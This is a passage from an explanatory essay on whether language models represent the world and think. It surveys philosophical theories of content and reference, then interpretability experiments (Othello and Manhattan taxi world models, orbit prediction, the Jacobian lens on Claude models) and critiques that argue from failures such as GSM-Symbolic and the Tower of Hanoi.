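On structural theories, a state represents something by mirroring its structure, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, which had been trained only on text. The researchers gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to label the 1's direction. When the examples covered only north and east, the model could still label south and west. Given examples that paired number codes with names for reds, it could also match codes with names for blues. It could handle rotated grids too, where memorised labels would have been wrong. So the model's words for directions seem to stand in the right relations to one another,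 and a few examples can link all of them to a grid.

However, structure alone can't determine what a state is about, because many things share the same structure. A wheel's four spokes are arranged like the points of a compass, so a state with that structure could be about either. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid this problem by locating meaning in the relations among concepts. They note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist. But Ned Block, whose version of this theory they build on, included links to perception and action among the relations, and a text-only model has those links only in a loose sense.

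A theory of content must also explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. We could say that the state means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Teleological theories avoid this by holding that a state is about whatever selection gave it the function of detecting. If the frog's ancestors survived because the state helped them catch flies, it is about flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

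Training is also a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random whereas training adjusts the weights towards a lower loss, but they think this makes no difference, because both processes favour what works. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has raised the more serious doubt that, because pretraining selects for predicting tokens, the resulting states may have the function of tracking tokens rather than things. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model may track things as a means of predicting tokens. This seems right in principle, as Chalmers's comparison with evolution suggests. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on post-training instead. When raters prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that help to produce them, and those states acquire the function of representing the facts.

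### Answers to three challenges

Goldstein and Levinstein use these theories to answer three challenges. One is that models lack sensory grounding. They return to the octopus and find its case unclear. The octopus carries information about the catapult if it can predict what the islanders will say about the catapult, but it may have no state that is structured like a catapult or that selection has adapted to tracking one. They also suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists did about atoms that nobody could see, but they admit there is little direct evidence that models explicitly form such hypotheses.

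Besides making the point about means and ends, Goldstein and Levinstein answer the stochastic parrots argument by citing abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples, and the internal structure that researchers have found. They also argue that the objection proves too much, because human thinking involves a great deal of statistical learning. Bender (2024), in another lecture, calls the retort that people are also stochastic parrots "inherently dehumanizing", since it casts doubt on the agency of the person it is addressed to. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that people understand, and argue from this that learning from patterns can't rule understanding out.

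The last challenge to the claim that a model's internal states are about anything is that models merely memorise. Memorising is no obstacle if a state only has to carry information about something to be about it, because a stored sentence about Paris carries information about Paris. It would be a problem if being about something required flexible reasoning, but Goldstein and Levinstein point to small networks that memorised at first and later switched to a general method. They conclude that models represent the world but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

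### Words that descend from speakers

Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke is wrong, but he has still said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants.

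According to Saul Kripke's theory in *Naming and Necessity*, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of its history. People began using the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) stresses that such a chain is external to the speaker's mind and may have started before the speaker was born. Luke's own beliefs about Peano could pick out the wrong person. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake as his message. His one substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel and nobody else. If such beliefs fixed what names refer to, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Hilary Putnam added that we also defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

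If this is right, a model's training data is more than form, because it consists of words with histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may make a model's "Peano" refer to Peano even though the model, like Luke, has no access to them. Bender and Koller had argued that a system can't learn what words mean from form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a word can refer even if its user hasn't learned what connects it to the world.

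The argument works only if a model belongs to the community that uses the words, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are best at connections between words. It may also require an intention, since Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it the same way as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that small children refer to things without being able to explain what reference is, so the intention can't be very demanding. They leave open whether models have it. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers built it to continue past usage, and Pepp drops the requirement.

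Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would say his words referred to things outside the chamber. This shows that isolation from the world isn't enough to rule out reference. But Izzy has a human brain, and we assume he wants to get out. Our belief that he has thoughts may be the only reason we accept that his words refer.

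Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the words a model produces. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences without knowing French may or may not be saying something meaningful, but whether that person has a mind is a separate question. However, a similar history can also give thoughts their content. Luke's mistaken belief is about Peano for the same reason his message is. So if a model has internal states that otherwise work like beliefs, the history of its training text could determine what they are about.

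### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no views of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and ask how it could explain meaningful text that nobody has written before.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning. By definition, only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can give words this kind of meaning. Printed copies have derivative meaning. If a page of the biography falls into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

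The meaning of new sentences is harder to explain. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a library. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole has no meaning. Another program might take a sentence and swap each name for a different one. Its output could be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since replacing words while keeping the grammar can also yield "serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that language models preserve intelligibility. The models produce intelligible text because they were trained on it, and would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore inherit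 meaning from its training text even if the model has no beliefs.

A model's words could inherit their reference from earlier uses in its training data. This accounts well for most of what models write, but new names are a problem for it. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. In a second version, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that even the objects are new. Lederman and Mahowald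 expect models to manage this but say it needs much more testing.

A defender of the library view has to find a person who supplied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **Raters** may have taught the model to refer. But models without such training can probably do the task well enough too.
- **Developers** may have intended the output to be meaningful, as a thermometer's makers intend its numbers to indicate temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But then two identical models could differ in whether their text meant anything, if one team had built its model as a chatbot and the other only to measure the probability of sentences.
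- **The user** may intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a program that generated random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **Readers** may give the name its reference by interpreting it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but readers can interpret marks that the wind has left in sand equally well.

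They argue that it is simpler to suppose the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On the interpretive account of thought, a system has an intention if attributing that intention to it explains its behaviour well enough. So anyone who thinks this account may be right should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

The Marion Starlight case is weaker than it looks because the chatbot may not have settled on anyone, as in Shanahan's guessing game about an animal. Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the model would reveal Robespierre on one run and Saint-Just on another, the name hadn't referred to either of them. Researchers could check this by running the end of the conversation many times. The picture version avoids the problem because the parts are already on the page. But a defender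 of the library view can say that a new name gets its reference from the ordinary words around it. In "call the triangle at the top Zib", the words "triangle" and "top" determine what "Zib" refers to, and their meaning is inherited. New names are therefore some evidence against the library view, but they don't refute it.

### What images, tools and rewards change

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on form alone. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images as well as text, and represent both in a shared space where a picture of a cat can lie close to the word "cat". On a causal theory, images shorten the chain between the model's states and the cat, since light from the cat produced the picture. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think that a sceptic who is right about text-only models will have established very little. Mollo and Millière hold that images are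 neither necessary nor sufficient for content about the world, since a network might treat pictures as one more source of patterns. They think content depends on whether training selected the network's states for keeping track of things.

Tools let a model act and find out that it was wrong, which a stock of pictures can't do. When Claude tested a rule for Knuth's problem, the printed result depended on the arrows themselves, not on what anyone had written about them. A coding agent that looks for a function in the wrong file gets an error message and can look elsewhere. Google's PaLM-E controls a robot arm that can pick out a bag of potato chips when a user asks for it. In such cases the system gets information from a thing and uses it to deal with that same thing, which makes both the information condition and the use condition easier to meet.

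Rewarding correct answers matters most on the teleological account. During pretraining, a state that helps a model predict a popular mistake is as useful as one that tracks the truth. If most writers say that bats are blind, the model predicts their text better by expecting "blind". Rewarding correct answers favours states that track the truth, but only where a program can check the answers. It is therefore better at giving states the function of representing sums and computer code than the function of representing bats. Human raters can judge answers about bats, but they reward whatever they believe. A teleological theorist would have a stronger case if developers rewarded a model for acting successfully on the things themselves, for example by using a robot arm to pick up the right bag.

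## What has been found inside the models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. It could reach that answer by word association, since "webs" and "legs" probably often appear near "eight" in its training text. Or it could first form an internal state that represents a spider and then use it to find the number of legs. Both would produce the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened.

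If language models only copy shallowly, their networks should contain little more than stored phrases and associations between words. On functional accounts of thinking, a model that thinks should also form intermediate states, like the one for the spider, that help produce the answer and that it can reuse for other questions. Some of these states might together form a world model, an internal structure that tracks the situation a text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a game.

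### Reading a state and changing it

As a network processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the text from the activations alone, and then test it on new texts. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about that fact. But Millière and Buckner point out that this shows only a correlation, and the network may not use the information.

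To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at choosing the verb, so the model must have been using that information.

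Such a causal intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a network's output. In a good experiment, researchers therefore predict which new answer the change should produce and check that random changes of the same size don't also produce it.

### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A list of moves such as F5, D6, C3 therefore gives the discs' positions but not their current colours. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on such lists without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it learned to produce legal moves with high probability, and that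 probes classified each square as black, white or empty from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that a disc seemed to have the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, which it couldn't have done by continuing the list of moves from memory.

The probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have been computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, and his colleagues later found that a much simpler linear probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights, was enough. It worked when they used it to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.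 Which moves are legal also depends on whose discs are whose.

However, networks trained on Othello do not all learn the board equally well. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two of Li's networks on different openings that lead to the same position. A network that keeps track of the board should allow the same continuations after each opening. The network trained on artificially generated games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed. The earlier tests had found little difference between the two.

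### Taxi routes and a street map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. Some transformers were trained only on the shortest routes, others on the shortest routes after street lengths had been randomly changed to imitate traffic, and others on random routes. All of them almost always produced a legal next turn. On new trips, the transformer trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

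Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's ability to make legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

As with Othello, the researchers therefore tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the others scored far worse. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by its routes, the result had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate produced a much better map, so the network's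 mistakes weren't just random.

Detours showed the same weakness. Without them, 99 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. When the researchers replaced about one turn in a hundred with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share fell to 66 per cent. When they replaced one in ten, it fell to 6 per cent.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. From its activations, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network chose the right move for the new position. It chose that move in only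 8 per cent of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never without an edit. The network also has an internal compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to how the network stores its map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections by overlapping patterns of activity, and when the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over. The map is still good in these cases, but the network has lost track of its position on it. This happens mainly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which almost never occurred in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn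 rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The score for continuations from the same intersection rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so the repair reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

The networks trained on shortest routes look very different inside:

| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | Same-intersection test (1 is perfect) | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
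| Shortest | 99% | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96% | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Beckmann and colleagues found that these networks also have a compass but represent the streets poorly, so Vafa and colleagues were right about them. A network can find the shortest route almost every time by following rules of thumb that work on ordinary trips, without anything like a full map.

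The two groups also mean different things by a world model. Vafa and colleagues require a network to accept all valid routes and no others, while Beckmann and colleagues look for an internal map that the network uses. The network trained on random routes meets only the second standard. That standard matters more for deciding whether the network merely associates directions with one another, because an accurate map that guides most of its turns is more than such associations, even if the network sometimes misuses the map.

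### Orbits without the law of gravitation

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict where planets will go has also learned why they go there. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A description of the ellipses is of little use for problems other than orbits, but Newton's law applies to many of them.

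Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the correct force on a planet, and had it predict other forces. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need few examples. A program that searched for a formula to fit the predictions found nonsensical laws, which differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

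In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than tokens for opposite ends of the solar system. The trained network had only partly learned which intervals were close together, so it couldn't reliably work out distances, which it needed to calculate the force.

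Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added some noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. Simple probes could then read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when the network was given 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly when it was given only two. In each case, they could read off the other quantity less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, when the time steps are short, a planet's last two positions determine the next one.

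Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits better than the Newtonian ones, and Kepler was thinking about the planets although he didn't know the law of gravitation. Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore isn't enough to conclude that it only copies. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they haven't shown that either kind of network relies on the quantities the probes found to make its predictions. They also changed the set-up, so their results don't show that the original network was Keplerian. It counts more against the original network that its implied laws changed from one set of solar systems to another.

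### Unspoken steps in large models

The networks in these experiments never learned a human language, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced similar intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and something like a simple association.

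The same researchers found that the model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a likely ending for the next line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

The group later developed a more general method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the last layer, where the network computes its probabilities. For each layer ℓ they calculate

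J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They average over 1,000 texts to remove effects that belong to one context. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model write that token sooner or later.

For the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else. The model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

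The researchers found a planned rhyme in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began that line. When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned ending influenced the word before it.

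Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate for another of the same kind produced the answer that fitted the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also considered whether the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the answer "6". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers, but it took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

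A single state can also serve several purposes. The researchers swapped the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

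Gurnee and colleagues also found that changing a model's activations affected some tasks but not others. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In other experiments, they removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions.

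Anthropic's summary of the work describes this as losing "higher-order cognitive functions". That description doesn't quite fit, because the removal also harmed translation but hardly affected a task in which the model had to pick the odd one out. Still, the results make it harder to treat fluent writing as a sign of thought, because a model can write fluently without the states that seem to carry its intermediate steps. They also make it harder to argue that models do nothing beyond producing fluent writing.

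The lens only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens. The company that makes the models did the work, but *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

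In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the results with their theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes work separately until information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. They call the discovery of something similar in a language model a landmark, but point out differences. In the brain, activity in the workspace sustains itself by circulating between regions. A language model has almost nothing of the kind, because within a single pass activity moves only from earlier layers to later ones. On a functional account of thinking, this difference matters only if it prevents the model from doing something thinking requires, such as returning to an earlier step and revising it. A model can partly make up for the difference by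 writing down its intermediate results and rereading them.

### What follows for thinking

These experiments refute the claim that a language model's output depends only on which words tend to occur together in text. A network with only that information would have no internal representation of the board to edit, and no representation of the unmentioned spider to replace with one of an ant. Gilestro argues that the evidence from inside models rules out crude versions of the mimicry objection, though he doesn't think it settles whether the models understand anything.

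Someone who thinks that models only associate could accept the finding about the spider and call it another link in a chain of associations. "Webs" brings up "spider", and "spider" together with "legs" brings up "eight". Gottlieb and colleagues would still count this as associative thinking. The France experiment is harder to explain this way, because the effect of the state for France depends on the question. Even so, a large enough set of associations between pairs of ideas could produce the right answers.

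Better evidence against the associative view comes from a sum that Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. As the activity moved through the layers, the lens showed first 21, then 42 and finally 49. Further interventions confirmed that the model used these values at the depths where they appeared. The model's training text may well not have contained this sum, and each result is the input to the next step. This is much closer to following a method than to being reminded of something. As with the pocket calculator, though, under the transition account it would count as thinking only if the states really stand for numbers.

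It is less clear whether a network that relies on a patchwork of rules is thinking. The taxi network trained on shortest routes used a compass and a set of rules, and it did very well until it had to take a detour. That failure counts heavily against it on Ryle's dispositional account, since a thoughtful driver would cope. On the transition account, a patchwork could still involve thinking if the rules operate on states that are about something. A compass that represents the direction of the destination might qualify, even without a map.

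Networks may also learn rules of thumb before they learn something more accurate. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They took this as evidence that the networks had learned the legal moves rather than the board. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network similarly represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar patterns, but that it also developed an accurate map. The network first learned to group intersections by their legal turns and only later learned to tell them apart reliably. The grouping remained useful because if the network mistook one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn would still be legal.

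None of this shows that the states are beliefs. A belief normally guides what someone says and does in many different situations. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish, so it's hard to say which language it believed the passage was in. The researchers caused this conflict, and without their interference, what the model says about a text usually matches what it does with it. But the experiment shows that the two can depend on different internal states. The state for "spider" may also be only a temporary step towards an answer.

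The results on small networks also may not apply to current language models. The largest taxi network had 1.5 billion weights and learned only from lists of directions. Such experiments show what training on next-token prediction can produce, but not what a model trained on a large part of the internet has learned about cities or planets. Language models can be inconsistent too, however. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles about how three people are seated. It solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Its consistency score was only 0.21. The later experiments on Claude tested different abilities, so they don't show whether newer models still have this weakness.

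The kind of training data also seems to matter a great deal, since both the small Othello and taxi networks learned a better world model from random moves than from skilled ones. A likely reason is that skilled players and drivers rarely end up in odd positions, so a network that copies them seldom has to work out what to do there. If that is right, a language model that learned only from polished solutions might be similarly unprepared for unusual situations. Reinforcement learning could help, because the model learns from its own attempts, including those that go wrong before they succeed.

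## What failures and new results show

Critics of language models often argue from failures like the taxi network's trouble with detours. A model solves a problem, someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, and the model gets it wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain cognitive capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
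2. The model fails on a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would wonder whether the student had cheated or had memorised the answers to questions he kept reusing.

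A failure only lowers our confidence that a model has an ability, and by how much depends on how often a model with that ability would fail anyway. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident that a model can do arithmetic, and that it would fail a certain variant of a problem 30 per cent of the time if it can and 90 per cent of the time if it can't. One failure would lower our confidence to about 57 per cent, and further failures with the same cause would lower it only a little more.

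### Four difficulties

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence, but they raise four difficulties. The most general is that a failure may have an explanation other than an inability to think. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker's internal capacities enable her to do, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. Someone who knows the grammar of her language may still garble a long sentence when she is tired. Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". But a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is more like a limit of perception than of thought.

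Such an excuse is useful only if we can test it. If tokens are the problem, the model should count a word's letters correctly when the user types a space after each letter. Gilestro describes how Strachan and colleagues looked for the cause of another failure. GPT-4 did poorly at recognising when someone in a story had committed a faux pas, and they traced this to its tendency to avoid definite answers, not to a failure to infer what the characters knew.

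People also make systematic mistakes on tasks they are able to do. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the story said that the mother had died. The two mistakes are comparable when the answer is hasty, but most people notice the problem with Moses once someone repeats the question slowly. A model that kept giving the same answer after rereading the story would have a more serious problem.

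Another difficulty is contamination, where the test questions or close variants of them were in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the safest remedy is to write new questions, but it's unclear how new they have to be. If researchers only change the names in a well-known story about a false belief, a model that has memorised the story may still answer correctly. A critic who dismisses a success as contamination should therefore say how different a question would have to be for success to count.

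Finally, the argument depends on how strictly we define the capacity. Some psychologists hold that having a belief includes feeling uncomfortable when evidence contradicts it, which would probably rule out language models. On Dennett's much less demanding account, a chess computer may have beliefs. Similarly, someone may know exactly how to solve a puzzle but be unable to write out 255 moves without a mistake, and we have to decide whether reasoning includes being able to do that.

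### Unlikely answers and small kiwis

Failures are more informative when a theory predicts them. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that systems trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if its likelihood has nothing to do with the task. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding only requires counting back, so an unlikely message should be no harder to decode this way than a likely one.

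A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model decoded 92 per cent of messages in the most probable group but only 47 per cent in the least probable group. The rarity of the task mattered less than it had for earlier models. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first. But when the researchers made a sorting task harder, the model did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

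These results fit neither view well. A system that merely produced likely text would get almost none of the improbable messages right, but o1-preview got nearly half. It still did worse on them than on ordinary messages, whereas a system that reliably counted back through the alphabet would do equally well on both. A plausible explanation is that the model decodes with some errors, and its bias toward likely text corrects those errors in ordinary messages and adds to them in strange ones. People reading bad handwriting get similar help from familiar phrases. *Embers of Autoregression* itself calls it remarkable that next-word predictors can do such tasks at all.

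GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is so widely used that models may have seen the questions in training, a problem known as contamination. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some had seen the originals. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

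Mirzadeh and colleagues also take it as a sign of fragile reasoning that scores varied from one set of 100 questions to another. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model, the best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. But chance alone can produce differences of that size. If a student has a 0.8 chance of getting each question right, her scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of

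√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points,

and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. The variation therefore adds little to the fact that the model makes mistakes.

Their test with irrelevant remarks is more persuasive. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in the worst case by more than 65 per cent. The researchers also gave two small models correctly solved examples of other problems with irrelevant remarks, but this didn't help.

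Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models try to reproduce the reasoning steps in their training data. That fits the kiwi error well, because in school problems nearly every number matters, and a model could easily have learned to use them all. It fits less well with the rest of o1-mini's answer, where the model chose the right operation for each of the other numbers. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models make the same mistake.

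### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed argument from failure came from Apple in June. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

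The method is to move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N discs, then M(N) = 2M(N−1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so N discs take

2^N − 1 moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with more discs their accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

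One possible explanation is that a longer solution gives more opportunities for a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless solution is p raised to the number of moves. The table shows this chance at 99.99 per cent accuracy per move, and the length of the answer at ten tokens per move. The ten-token estimate comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus largely wrote.

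| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.7% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 97% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 90% | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 4% | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | about 10.5 million |

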